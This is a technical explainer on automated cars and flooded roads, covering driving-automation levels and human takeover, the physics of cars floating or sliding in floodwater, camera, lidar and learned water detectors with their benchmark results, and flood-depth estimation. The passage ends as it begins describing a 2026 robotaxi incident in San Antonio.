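# Flooded roads and other rare conditions in automated driving: human takeover and targeted training data

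## Automated driving, rare conditions and what floodwater does to a car

In automated driving, hardware and software, rather than a person, steer, brake and watch the road. The most visible form is the robotaxi, a ride-hailing car that normally has nobody in the driver's seat. Robotaxis handle ordinary city traffic well but are less dependable in conditions they seldom meet, such as a flooded underpass or a power cut that turns off every traffic light in a district. Engineers call such a situation an edge case, meaning that it comes up so rarely in a system's training and testing that nobody can reliably predict how the system will behave.

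Flooding has the fullest public record of any edge case, especially since April 2026, when an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, detected floodwater in San Antonio and drove into it at reduced speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the event. Researchers have been slow to study the problem. Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026), whose *FRED* is a set of sensor recordings from flooded Australian roads, found many public datasets for night, rain and snow but very few with labelled water hazards.

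### The parts of a driving system

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It uses "dynamic driving task" for what a driver does from second to second: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination or deciding whether to travel at all. So whoever runs a robotaxi fleet decides whether to send a car out into a storm, however well the car drives.

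A conventional automated driving system splits driving into stages. Sensing turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar returns (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including lanes, kerbs, pedestrians and other cars. Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering angle, braking and motor power. A flooded road mostly tests sensing and planning, and either can fail even if the other works. Sensing has to detect that the surface ahead is water, and planning needs a rule or a learned tendency that makes the car respond correctly.

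End-to-end learned systems merge these stages into one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Engineers train it largely on recordings of human driving. The network has access to details such as ripples on a sheet of water, which a staged planner that receives only a list of objects and lanes would miss unless engineers had included them in its input. But an end-to-end network has no obvious place for a rule such as "stop if the water is deeper than 20 cm", and it can learn little about floods from recordings with almost no floods in them. Many developers therefore combine large learned networks with separate safety checks.

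### Where the person stands

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (anywhere, in all conditions). Three of them matter here.

At Level 2, which SAE calls "partial driving automation" and most people call driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays responsible. Noticing a flooded road is the driver's job even when the driver has stopped paying attention, because the levels describe roles, not how well anyone performs them.

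At Level 3, an automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions. The person in the seat may look away but must respond to a transition demand, the system's request to take over (SAE writes "request to intervene"). The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after making the demand. SAE compares the person to someone who will hear a fire alarm without having watched it. But if the system fails to recognise floodwater as a problem, it won't issue a transition demand, and the person has no duty to be looking.

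At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe stop when it cannot go on, without relying on a person to take over. Anyone on board is a passenger. Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles.

Every Level 3 or Level 4 system has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and times in which it is approved to drive itself. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Fuad and Qian (2026) observe in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* that developers typically leave flooded roads out of the domain. But water can cover a road that was inside the domain an hour earlier, and SAE leaves it to the driving system to determine when a change in conditions requires a stop.

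A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state to which a system brings the car when the trip cannot or should not continue. SAE's definition covers anything from halting in the lane to pulling off the road or returning to a depot. The purpose is to reduce the risk of a crash, which suits a failed sensor better than a flood. A car that halts in its lane while water rises around it is hardly stable, so where and how early it stops matter as much as whether it stops.

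Manual override means any human intervention that replaces or redirects the system's driving. It can come from a driver in the seat, a member of staff elsewhere, or someone sent to the car to drive it away or arrange its recovery. Staff elsewhere may give remote assistance (advice or permission, while the car's own system keeps steering and braking) or, less commonly, do remote driving over a data link. SAE illustrates remote assistance with a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote worker looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. It would be much harder for the worker to decide whether the car should proceed through a stretch of brown water.

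### How water moves a car

A car holds its place in moving water as long as the grip of its tyres exceeds the push of the current. Smith, Modra and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows*, a study from the Water Research Laboratory at UNSW Sydney, write the condition like this:

μ (W − B − L) > ½ ρ A C v²

The left side is the tyres' grip, where W is the car's weight, B the buoyancy, L the uplift from water striking the car, and μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The right side is the current's push, where ρ is the density of water, A the area of the car that the water strikes, C a drag coefficient and v the speed of the flow. Rising water weakens the grip by increasing B, which takes weight off the tyres, and strengthens the push by increasing A. The push is proportional to the square of the speed, so a current twice as fast pushes four times as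 hard.

An idealised car that weighs 2,100 kg and has a watertight, flat floor of 8 m² floats once it displaces its own weight of water. A cubic metre of water weighs 1,000 kg, so the water must stand 2,100 ÷ (1,000 × 8) ≈ 0.26 m above the floor. If the floor is 0.17 m above the road, buoyancy alone lifts the car in about 0.43 m of water, which is just below an adult's knee.

The current will usually move the car before it floats. The figures below apply the stability condition to the same car, 4.7 m long and broadside to the flow. They use a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a drag coefficient of 2.0, as Smith and colleagues do for their stability curves. The figures leave out uplift and the water's push on the wheels.

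| Water above the floor | Depth over the road | Weight left on the tyres | Current that slides the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 m | 0.27 m | 1,300 kg | 2.9 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.37 m | 500 kg | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 0.42 m | 100 kg | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.26 m | 0.43 m | almost none | almost any |

In the top two rows, a car that can withstand a fast stream slides in a walking-pace current once the water is ten centimetres deeper.

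The friction value is deliberately low. Engineers in the 1960s started from 0.5 for a smooth, wet country causeway, then took off 10% because tyres grip less sideways than in braking, 20% because a slipping tyre grips less than one on the point of slipping, and another 20% for debris under the wheels. A car that starts to slide rarely recovers, because its tyres then grip less and the current often carries it towards deeper and faster water.

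Water that leaks into the cabin weighs the car down. A layer 0.10 m deep over 4 m² of cabin floor weighs 400 kg, so the example car would need another 0.05 m of water outside to float. But leaking takes time, so a car that drives straight into deep water is most buoyant in the first moments. Smith and colleagues also note that modern cars have better dust seals than the cars in most older experiments, which makes them more like the watertight box.

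Full-size tests indicate how much a real car differs from a box. According to UNSW's *How floodwaters can turn cars into death traps* (2016), a 1.05-tonne Toyota Yaris floated in 60 cm of water and a 2.5-tonne Nissan Patrol in 95 cm. If the Yaris has a floor area of 7 m² and a clearance of 0.12 m, the box calculation gives a floating depth of 27 cm, less than half the measured depth. Water fills the engine bay and wheel arches, so the car displaces less water than its outline suggests. The box calculation gives the shallowest depth at which a car could float, which is useful when the aim is to stay out of floodwater.

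A real car also lifts unevenly. In most cars, the engine holds the front down while the nearly watertight cabin and boot lift the rear. The back wheels lose their grip first, and the car swings around its front wheels. In many of the videos that Smith and colleagues reviewed, the car then rolled off the edge of the causeway. An electric car with a heavy battery along its floor spreads its weight more evenly and may behave differently. The two test cars were a 2006 Yaris and a 1998 Patrol, so the tests don't show whether it does.

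Hydroplaning is a separate danger. A tyre at speed cannot push water aside fast enough, so it rides up on a thin film and can no longer steer or brake the car. This happens in shallow water on fast roads. Slowing down prevents it, but does not stop a car from floating or being carried away by a current. A driving system that responds to all water by slowing down will therefore handle a wet motorway well but drive into a flooded dip where it should stop.

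Floods can also wash out the road surface, and the muddy water hides the hole. Water can damage a car well before the car floats. The air intake of a typical passenger car sits 0.2 to 0.3 m above the ground, according to *Research on the disaster bearing characteristics system*, a study of flooding in underground urban spaces, and an engine that draws in water can stall and strand the car. Electric cars have no such intake, but their underbody batteries become sensitive to water at a depth of roughly 15 to 25 cm, according to Fuad and Qian, who mention this range in passing and do not test it.

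### Official advice and published limits

Flood engineers express the danger as a limit on depth, plus a limit on depth multiplied by flow speed. The Australian limits in widest use date from a 2011 review by Shand and colleagues, which Smith and colleagues reproduce:

| Class of car | Depth limit, still water | Depth limit at 3 m/s | Depth × speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small passenger car, under 1,250 kg | 0.3 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m²/s |
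| Large passenger car, over 1,250 kg | 0.4 m | 0.15 m | 0.45 m²/s |
| Large four-wheel drive, over 2,000 kg, clearance above 0.22 m | 0.5 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m²/s |

The 2,100 kg car, with its 0.17 m of clearance, counts as a large passenger car. In still water it should go no deeper than 0.4 m, close to the 0.43 m at which the box floats. At 1.5 m/s the limit drops to 0.3 m. The example's second row, 0.37 m of water at 1.3 m/s, is close to the 0.45 line. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both estimates are cautious. The box floats in shallower water than a real car would, and the limits include a safety margin.

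Nobody has measured at full scale how large the margin is for this class of car. Smith and colleagues tested the small car and the four-wheel drive and found both more stable than the limits imply. They kept the limits anyway because neither car was the most vulnerable of its class and conditions in a laboratory tank are less severe than in a flood. The tests were also indirect, because a real current around a whole car would have needed more than 12 cubic metres of water a second. The team instead winched the cars sideways through still water and measured the force of the flow on a 1:18 model. Most other limits are based on parked vehicles, as *A New Semi-Empirical Model to Predict Vehicle Instability in Urban Flooding* (2025) points out, and experiments on moving ones have only recently begun. Most of this evidence therefore does not cover a robotaxi that enters water at speed.

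Advice to the public is simpler and varies more. In *Turn Around Don't Drown*, the US National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (0.30 m) of rushing water will carry away most cars and 2 feet (0.61 m) will carry away SUVs and trucks. The figure for most cars is consistent with the Australian limits. The figure for SUVs is less strict, since 0.61 m is deeper than the Australian table allows for a heavy four-wheel drive even in still water.

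*Your car's float point*, from the Australian state emergency service Victoria SES, errs in the other direction, towards caution. It lists the depths at which cars start to move in a 3.6 km/h current as 15 cm for a small car, 30 cm for a mid-sized one and 45 cm for a four-wheel drive. UNSW gave the same figures for its Yaris and its Patrol. A current of 3.6 km/h is 1 m/s, so the small car's depth times speed is 0.15 m²/s, half the limit Smith and colleagues found conservative. The 15 cm figure makes sense as a warning to drivers, but as a threshold in a driving system it would be very cautious for a light car and even more so for a heavy robotaxi.

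### The human baseline

People drive into floods too, so any assessment of automated cars should include a comparison with human drivers. Floods killed 230 people in the United States in 2025, 66 of them in vehicles, according to the National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026). The agency counted 145 flood deaths in 2024, 34 of them in vehicles (*2024 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities*, 2025), and 70 in 2023, 26 of them in vehicles (*2023 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities*, 2024). Over the three years, 126 of the 445 deaths, or 28%, were in vehicles. The 2025 total was unusually high compared with the ten-year average of 118 flood deaths a year in the National Weather Service's long-run table.

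Older and more familiar figures are higher. *Turn Around Don't Drown* cites a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimate that over half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water. *Analysis of Flood Fatalities in the United States, 1959–2019* (2021) reports 57.8%, but only among deaths with known circumstances, which were 59% of the total. The confirmed share of all deaths is about a third. A single disaster can also change the yearly figure considerably. Texas had 144 of the deaths in 2025, most of them at campsites, in homes or outdoors. In the rest of the country, more than half of the victims (46 of 86) died in vehicles.

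Even counts for a single year differ by source. *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities*, a report in the Pennsylvania newspaper the Butler Eagle, quotes the weather service as counting 42 drivers among 79 flood deaths in 2023, but the agency's own table lists 26 among 70. For Australia, the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre, cites a share of 49% between 1900 and 2015. A few dozen vehicle deaths a year is a safer summary for the United States than any percentage.

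None of these figures is a rate. Nobody counts how often human drivers turn back from a flooded road or cross it without harm, so the tables can't show whether a robotaxi handles the same road better or worse than a person.

*Analysis of Flood Fatalities in the United States* attributes 86% of flood deaths with known circumstances to people who deliberately drove or walked into the water. This must overstate the share, because the paper counts every vehicle death as deliberate. An Australian study by Haynes and colleagues, summarised by Smith and colleagues, gives better evidence of how people misjudge floods. It found that most victims knew about the flood but were surprised by its depth and speed.

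### Wet road or uncrossable road

An automated car, too, has to judge whether it can cross water as well as detect it. Every rainstorm leaves water on the road, and a robotaxi that stopped for all of it would be useless and a hazard to the traffic behind. It has to identify untraversable water, meaning water too deep or too fast for that particular car to cross safely. Detecting water takes only a yes-or-no decision about the surface, but whether the car can cross depends on the depth, the current, the state of the road underneath and the car's own weight and clearance, and a view of the surface from the front shows very little of that.

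Estimating flood depth alone is difficult. Fuad and Qian note that many studies detect flooding in an image but fewer estimate how deep it is, and they know of no working service that provides street-level depth in real time. One earlier method compared the visible part of a half-submerged stop sign with its normal height and was off by about 12 cm on average. In the worked example, that error is larger than the difference in depth between a car that holds against a fast stream and one that slides at walking pace. Fuad and Qian's own model, trained on synthetic images of floods up to 40 cm deep, has an average error below one centimetre.

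Even a perfect depth reading would leave out the current and the road surface. Smith and colleagues consider flow speed notoriously hard to judge without instruments, even for a trained observer, and they discourage people at the roadside from applying the published limits. They instead support the emergency services' rule never to drive through floodwater. An automated car could follow that rule, but it would need to distinguish floodwater from the puddles it has to drive through every day.

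## How cameras, lidar and learned models detect water on a road

To stay out of floodwater, an automated car must detect water on the road early enough to stop. At 50 km/h, a car braking at a moderate 4 m/s² needs about 24 m. Water is hard to detect at that distance because a camera mostly records what the surface reflects, and a lidar often records nothing.

### Water in a camera image

Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Single Image Water Hazard Detection using FCN with Reflection Attention Units*, split the light that reaches a camera from a puddle into four parts:

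R(total) = R(reflect) + R(scatter) + R(bottom) + R(particles)

R(reflect) is the clear reflection of sky, trees or buildings, and R(scatter) is the blurred reflection from a ruffled surface. R(bottom) is light that enters the water and reflects back off the road underneath. R(particles) is light that reflects off suspended mud and makes floodwater look brown.

Smooth water reflects a larger share of light at shallower viewing angles, so reflection increases with distance from the camera. For a camera 1.5 m above flat water, Fresnel's equations give a reflected share of about 18% at 5 m, 63% at 20 m and 83% at 50 m. Distant water therefore looks like sky, while the same water close up looks like mud or wet asphalt.

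Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote separate software to detect distant and nearby water. *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections* (Rankin and Matthies, 2010) describes a detector for open water at roughly 20 to 100 m. For each ground pixel that might be water, it calculates which point of the sky the water would reflect, then compares the two colours. At closer range, the colour from inside the water outweighs the reflection, according to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, so JPL built another detector that relies on how colour varies across the water.

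A puddle's appearance depends on viewing position, wind, cloud and sediment as well as distance. Han and colleagues photographed one puddle from two positions and got different textures because it reflected different parts of the same trees. Some of the puddles they photographed were almost indistinguishable from the road.

Ripples are a more consistent sign, at least in video. Optical flow, the usual way to measure motion in video, works badly on water because it assumes a matt surface under even light. In *Water Detection through Spatio-Temporal Invariant Descriptors*, Mettes, Tan and Veltkamp (2015) instead find each pixel's most frequent brightness over a clip and subtract it, which removes the reflections and leaves the waves. They then measure how regularly the brightness of each small patch rises and falls. Their method has to compare the same patch of water from frame to frame, which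 is easy with a fixed surveillance camera but much harder from a moving car.

### Missing lidar points

Dry asphalt scatters a laser pulse in all directions, so some of the light returns to the sensor. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026), a study of navigation for unmanned boats, explains that water mostly absorbs the near-infrared pulse or reflects it away, which leaves an empty reading. *InvRGB+L* (2025) shows the same mirror-like reflection on a glossy whiteboard, which gave a strong echo only where the beam hit it head-on, while a matt wall gave much the same echo at every angle. A lidar on a car's roof always hits the road ahead at an angle, so light that reflects off water there mostly travels away from the sensor.

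Water therefore tends to appear as a hole in the point cloud, the set of 3D points that a lidar produces. The hole is useful evidence of water at short range but weak evidence further out. The lidar that Malone and colleagues used for FRED has beams 0.7° apart. If it is mounted 1.8 m above the road, neighbouring beams land about 3 m apart at a distance of 20 m and 15 m apart at 40 m, so a large puddle can fit between them. It is also specified to detect dark surfaces reliably only out to 45 m, so dry asphalt can leave holes beyond that distance too.

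Water can also make lidar record points in the wrong place. Foam on breaking waves or in a wake scatters the beam and gives noisy, isolated returns. Very calm water can reflect the pulse up to a structure overhead and back, so in a flooded underpass the lidar could plot the ceiling as if it lay beneath the road.

### What other sensors add

Radar works in the dark and in most weather, so it is good for tracking other vehicles in a storm (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). It is less useful for detecting water, because a smooth sheet of water, like smooth asphalt, reflects most of a shallow beam away from the sensor. Engineers have built radars that identify a wet surface from the polarisation of the echo, but Han and colleagues put the working range of these and similar active sensors at no more than 2 m, by which point the car is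 nearly in the water.

A stereo camera measures distance from the shift between two images taken side by side. Where water reflects an object, the camera measures the distance to the reflected object instead of the water's surface. The mirror image of a tree 30 m away appears about 30 m away but below ground, so a puddle that reflects trees looks like a pit. Few other things on a road look like this, so it is one of the more specific signs of water, provided there is something to reflect.

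Infrared cameras can detect water by how it absorbs or holds heat and light. In *Detection of Water Hazards for Autonomous Robotic Vehicles* (2006), NASA describes water as very dark in short-wave infrared, though surface reflections may limit the range and the method probably fails at night. Thermal cameras are suited to night use, when water is usually warmer than the surrounding ground, but their range is also uncertain because water seemed to darken with distance for reasons the engineers did not fully understand. NASA's *Multi-Sensor Mud Detection* used temperature, darkness and polarisation to look for mud and found none of them definitive alone.

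Light reflected off water vibrates mostly horizontally, so water stands out when a polarised camera compares a view through a horizontal filter with one through a vertical filter. Water insects use the same signal to find ponds, and Mettes and colleagues mention it as an explanation for why some insects lay their eggs on highways. This suggests that a polarised detector might also mistake a road surface for water.

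The polarisation signal also fades with distance. For a camera at the same height of 1.5 m, water 5 m away reflects about 28% of horizontally polarised light and 8% of vertically polarised light, according to Fresnel's equations. At 50 m the figures are 87% and 79%, which leaves little contrast. When Han and colleagues ran an earlier polarisation-based detector on their road images, it found 90% of the water pixels, but only 19% of the pixels it marked were water.

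Most designs combine several sensors because each fails differently. Possenti and colleagues caution that this fusion can hide both that a sensor has degraded and which one it is. Water makes this problem worse, because a fusion system that treats missing lidar points as a sensor fault and relies on the camera instead would discard one of the better signs that the road is flooded.

### Detectors built from rules

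JPL's work began with unmanned vehicles for rough terrain, where water could ruin the electronics or strand the machine. Rankin, Matthies and Huertas (2004), in *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation*, wrote rules by hand after studying 25 pairs of stereo images from six places. They used three main signs:

- **Colour.** A pixel counts as possible sky reflection if it is pale and bright, with saturation of at most 0.27 and brightness of at least 0.73 on scales from 0 to 1.
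- **Texture.** A patch counts if brightness hardly varies within a window of 9 by 9 pixels.
- **Stereo.** The software steps down each column of the distance image and marks the place where the measured points drop below ground level.

The program accepts a region as water if the stereo sign is present, or if colour and texture both indicate water. It discards very small regions and anything above the horizon.

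The group had previously used a classifier that learned the colours of water from examples, but gave it up partly because they had to retrain it at every new site. Fixed thresholds avoided the retraining but caused errors on snow, white rocks and overexposed patches. Colour alone was also unreliable. In NASA's pictures of a reservoir in Denver, a colour classifier labelled rippled water correctly but labelled still water as vegetation wherever it reflected trees.

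Between 2004 and 2009, JPL installed its water detection software on a vehicle that drove itself around a body of water, according to the JPL page of Arturo Rankin, who led the software work. The vehicle drove off-road at low speed, which is an easier test than a city street. Malone and colleagues note that JPL released no public dataset with its papers. Later researchers therefore had nothing to compare their own detectors against.

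### Segmentation networks and the reflection attention unit

Learned detectors replace the hand-written thresholds. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as water or road, to every pixel of an image. Its early layers apply small filters across the image to detect edges and colours, and later layers combine the results into larger patterns. Training adjusts the filters until the output matches outlines that people have drawn. This works well for objects with a stable appearance. Water's appearance depends on its surroundings, so a network can easily learn to recognise the surroundings in its training images instead of the water.

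Han and colleagues tried to give the network a more general clue. In a photograph, a reflection lies almost directly below the thing it reflects. Their reflection attention unit compares each spot with everything else in its column:

1. The unit receives a feature map, which is a grid of filter responses with the same layout as the image.
2. It averages neighbouring columns in pairs, then averages vertically until only 16 horizontal bands remain (8 in the smallest unit). Each band roughly summarises what lies at that height.
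3. It stretches every band over the full height of the grid, which gives 16 blurred maps.
4. It takes the difference between each blurred map and the original grid. A small difference means that the spot resembles whatever lies at that height in its column. A puddle under a cloud gives a small difference for the band that holds the cloud.
5. It stacks the differences on top of the original features and passes them to a further layer of filters, which learns which resemblances indicate water.

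The averaging lets the unit cope with a slightly tilted camera or a distorted lens, where source and reflection don't line up exactly.

Han and colleagues added five of these units to a standard segmentation network and tested it on 985 labelled images from two locations near Canberra, one with paved roads and one with dirt tracks. Accuracy is a poor measure for such images because water covers so little of them. The paved-road set has about 61 dry pixels for every water pixel, so a network that never marked any water would be 98.4% accurate. The team therefore reports the F-measure, which combines the share of marked pixels that are water (precision) with the share of water pixels that the network marks (recall).

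They also changed the training objective. With the usual one, the huge number of easy dry pixels swamps the few wet ones. Focal loss reduces their weight:

FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log(p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and γ sets how strongly to discount easy pixels. With γ = 2, a pixel with p = 0.9 gets a hundredth of its usual weight, and one with p = 0.5 gets a quarter.

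On paved roads, the network with the five units reached an F-measure of 70.1%. A version with five ordinary layers in their place reached 55.8%, so extra size alone does not explain the gain. On dirt tracks the gap was small, 81.7% against 78.6%.

Performance at a new site matters most for a car, and there the network's F-measure fell by more than half. It was 31.4% when Han and colleagues trained on the dirt tracks and tested on the paved roads, and 36.6% in the other direction. The units still helped, since the network without them scored only 9.2% and 23.0%. The same-site scores were also inflated, because the team split each set of images at random and near-identical frames could end up in both training and testing.

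The units are also slow. On a 2018 research computer, the network took 0.32 seconds to process a frame with them and 0.06 seconds without. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.4 m in the longer time and 0.8 m in the shorter. *AGSENet* (2024), a later network for detecting water on roads, cites the same heavy computation as a reason to look for a different approach, and treats water as a region that stands out from the rest of the scene. Matching reflections also doesn't help when no reflections are visible. Han and colleagues' network still missed distant puddles only a few pixels across and confused damp patches with standing water.

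### FRED: floods at five Australian sites

The Canberra images show puddles rather than floods at both locations, and they are no longer available because the storage service that held them has closed. FRED fills some of that gap. Malone and colleagues collected most of it around Brisbane after major flooding in early 2025. They drove a Renault Zoe manually at five sites, getting as close to the water as they safely could. Mount Cotton has puddles. Cambogan, Dairy Creek and Holmview have substantial floods, and at Pullenvale a stream runs over the road.

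The car carried front and rear 2.3-megapixel cameras, a 64-beam lidar with a 360-degree view, and a motion sensor with satellite correction that measured the car's position to within about 5 cm. The dataset has about 5,340 samples, or nine minutes of driving at roughly ten samples a second. After the water had gone, the team drove the same roads again, except at Mount Cotton, so that other researchers could build maps of them.

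People outlined water and road in images from the front camera. A tracking program carried the outlines from one frame to the next, and people checked and corrected them. The team could not label the lidar data the same way because most of the water has no lidar points. Instead, its software projects the existing points onto the image and gives each one the label at that spot.

Malone and colleagues score detectors by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area the two cover:

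IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

P is the set of pixels that the detector marks as water, and G is the set that really is water. Suppose G contains 1,000 pixels and P contains 800, of which 600 are correct. The overlap is 600 pixels and the combined area is 1,000 + 800 − 600 = 1,200 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 600 / 1,200 = 50%.

The formula is undefined when a frame has no water and the detector marks none, because both areas are zero. FRED scores such frames as 100%. This rewards a detector for marking no water on a dry road, but a detector that never marks anything gets a score equal to the share of dry frames at a site. A single pixel wrongly marked as water in a dry frame lowers that frame's score from 100% to zero.

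The team rebuilt the reflection attention unit inside a newer network, DeepLab V3, because the published code had errors. They trained it only on Mount Cotton data. The other methods were already trained on other data: GA-Nav on two collections of off-road terrain (RUGD and RELLIS), V-Flood on video of urban floods, and YOLOv8 on general water images. The table gives the average IoU at each site, in per cent.

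| Method | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Pullenvale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepLab V3 with reflection attention | 86.88 (training site) | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 17.99 |
| GA-Nav (RUGD) | 21.78 | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 20.83 |
| GA-Nav (RELLIS) | 23.0 | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 7.62 |
| V-Flood | 30.31 | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 19.53 |
| YOLOv8 | 19.22 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 24.88 |

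The network scored 86.88% on the same recording it was trained on, which shows only that it could fit those images. At the four other sites, the network scored between 6.93% and 31.06%. Han and colleagues' F-measures of 31.4% and 36.6% in new places are similar when converted to IoU with the formula F / (2 − F), which gives about 19% and 22%. The comparison is rough because the two studies average their scores differently, but a newer network did not solve the problem that JPL had with its colour classifier.

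One puddled road is very little training data for a flood detector, and the table can't show how a network would perform after training on hundreds of floods. V-Flood's results suggest that relevant examples help. Without any training on FRED, it averages 25.5% over the four sites outside Mount Cotton, compared with 18.7% for the network with reflection attention. Its best result is still only 43.42%.

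All the methods had trouble detecting distant water. At Cambogan, the network with reflection attention missed most of the flood at a moderate distance but outlined it fairly well close up, when a moving car would have less room to stop. The detectors also marked water on dry roads, often where there were shadows or the surface was uneven. Such false alarms can make a car brake unnecessarily.

Flooding also makes it harder for a car to work out where it is. Malone and colleagues tested eight programs that recognise a place by matching the current image against a library of images from the dry roads. A match counted as correct if it was within 10 m of the car's true position. On dry roads, all eight programs were right every time. On flooded roads, average accuracy fell by 4.8 to 8.0 percentage points for seven of them and by 18.2 for the eighth, CricaVPR. Cambogan was the hardest site, where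 CricaVPR's accuracy fell to 61.3%, while the small stream at Pullenvale made almost no difference. Some of the loss may be unrelated to water, because only the dry test images were taken on the same day as the library.

### Estimating depth

FRED's labels mark where the water is but not how deep it is. Lidar could in principle measure depth where the beam reaches the bottom and returns, as NASA suggested, but muddy floodwater prevents this. Most camera methods estimate depth by comparing the waterline with an object of known height, usually another vehicle.

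Fuad and Qian's 2026 model, FloodLlama, estimates water depth from an image, in whole centimetres. It is a vision-language model, a network that takes an image and a written instruction and outputs text. Fuad and Qian started from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights on street scenes from a game engine, where the exact depth is known. They prompt the model with the tyre height and ground clearance of the most prominent vehicle and instruct it to judge the waterline against that vehicle's wheels.

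After initial training on scenes with one vehicle, the model's depth estimates were off by an average of 5.65 cm. Further rounds with several vehicles per scene reduced the average error to 0.40 cm. The error grows with depth, from 0.18 cm in water up to 10 cm deep to 0.97 cm between 31 and 40 cm, where the water hides more of the wheels. In that deepest band, the model also underestimates the depth more often than it overestimates it, which is dangerous because a car could enter water too deep to cross.

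All these centimetre figures come from synthetic images. For real photographs, Fuad and Qian used 3,034 cropped pictures of vehicles with only three depth labels: no flood, up to about 30 cm, and deeper. A slimmed-down version of the model assigned the right label 98.6% of the time, against 86.6% for an earlier system. That is a strong result for sorting pictures, but it doesn't show that the model can measure depth to within one centimetre, or even ten. The best earlier result they cite for crowdsourced flood photographs is an average error of about 8 cm, from a system built on GPT-4o.

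The method has other limitations for a robotaxi. It needs another vehicle in view, and there may not be one in a flooded underpass at night. Its scale stops at 40 cm, slightly below the depth at which the 2,100 kg example car floats. It also treats each picture separately and needs more computing power than cars usually carry. It is better suited to the use Fuad and Qian intend, which is estimating depths from social media videos so that traffic agencies can close or reopen roads.

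*Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a system built from cheap hardware that fits in a farm vehicle. Two Raspberry Pi-class computers handle the camera, the weather sensors and the decisions, and a more powerful Jetson module takes over the heavier image processing. Up to three networks, each with its own training images, draw boxes around water. The system multiplies the networks' confidence by the share of the picture that each box fills, adds a bonus when several networks agree, and adjusts the total for humidity, temperature and pressure. A total of 0.15 means "some water" and 0.40 means "flooded".

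These labels don't measure depth in centimetres. They partly reflect how near the water is, because water fills more of the picture as the vehicle approaches. Even if all three networks mark the same box with a confidence of 0.8, the box has to cover about 12% of the picture to reach 0.40 without a contribution from the weather sensors, and distant floods will rarely cover that much.

In five clips of about 30 seconds each, the full system recognised 81% of the flooded frames it processed, while a single small network on the Raspberry Pi recognised 40%. With either setup, the slowest 1% of frames took about 2.6 seconds or more, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 36 m before it begins to brake. Sending every frame to one medium-sized network on the Jetson cut that time to under 0.4 seconds and gave an F-measure of 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the full system. That would be the better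 choice for a road car. None of the clips shows night or heavy rain, when a flood detector would often be needed.

### Using a map of the dry road

A car with an accurate map of the dry road could estimate depth without seeing the bottom or another vehicle. Still water is level, so its height at the edge is its height everywhere. The depth at any point x is the height of the water surface minus the mapped height of the road:

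depth(x) = z(water) − z(road at x)

If the water's edge is at an elevation of 12.40 m on the map and the lowest part of the underpass is at 11.85 m, the water there is 0.55 m deep. The car can calculate this before it enters the water.

Both steps have precedents. Rankin and colleagues took the height of a pool's surface from the points where water met the bank, then used it to fill in the parts of the surface where their stereo cameras gave wrong distances or none. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* describes a lidar version for boats. The software searches each column of the scan from the bottom up, skipping empty readings until it reaches the first solid return, which is usually the shore. It then fits a plane through those points. On a road, the lidar's failure to detect water would help, because the edge of the gap in the scan marks the waterline. FRED's dry runs provide the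 maps for testing such a method, although Malone and colleagues' own benchmarks cover only outlining water and recognising places.

The accuracy of the depth estimate depends mostly on the road's slope. On a road that falls by 5%, placing the water's edge 1 m too far forward or back shifts the estimated depth by 5 cm. An error of 5 m, which is plausible at a distance of 40 m given the gaps between lidar beams, shifts it by 25 cm. An error in the car's position on the map has a similar effect, so the trouble that image-matching programs have on flooded roads can also make the depth estimate less accurate. The estimate should improve as the car approaches, but it needs to be good enough while the car still has room to stop.

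The assumption of a level surface fails in fast-flowing water. The map also shows the road as it was when it was surveyed, so the estimated depth would be normal even over a hole that the flood has cut.

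## Why a car that detects floodwater may still drive in

A car can detect a flood and still drive into it, because detection gives the planning software only an estimate, and the software must then decide whether to stop. The clearest public example is the loss of a Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio on 20 April 2026.

### The San Antonio incident

The city's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that Monday, the radio station WMMO (2026) reported. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* mentions two flash flood warnings, rapidly rising water in low-lying areas and at least one rescue from fast-moving water.

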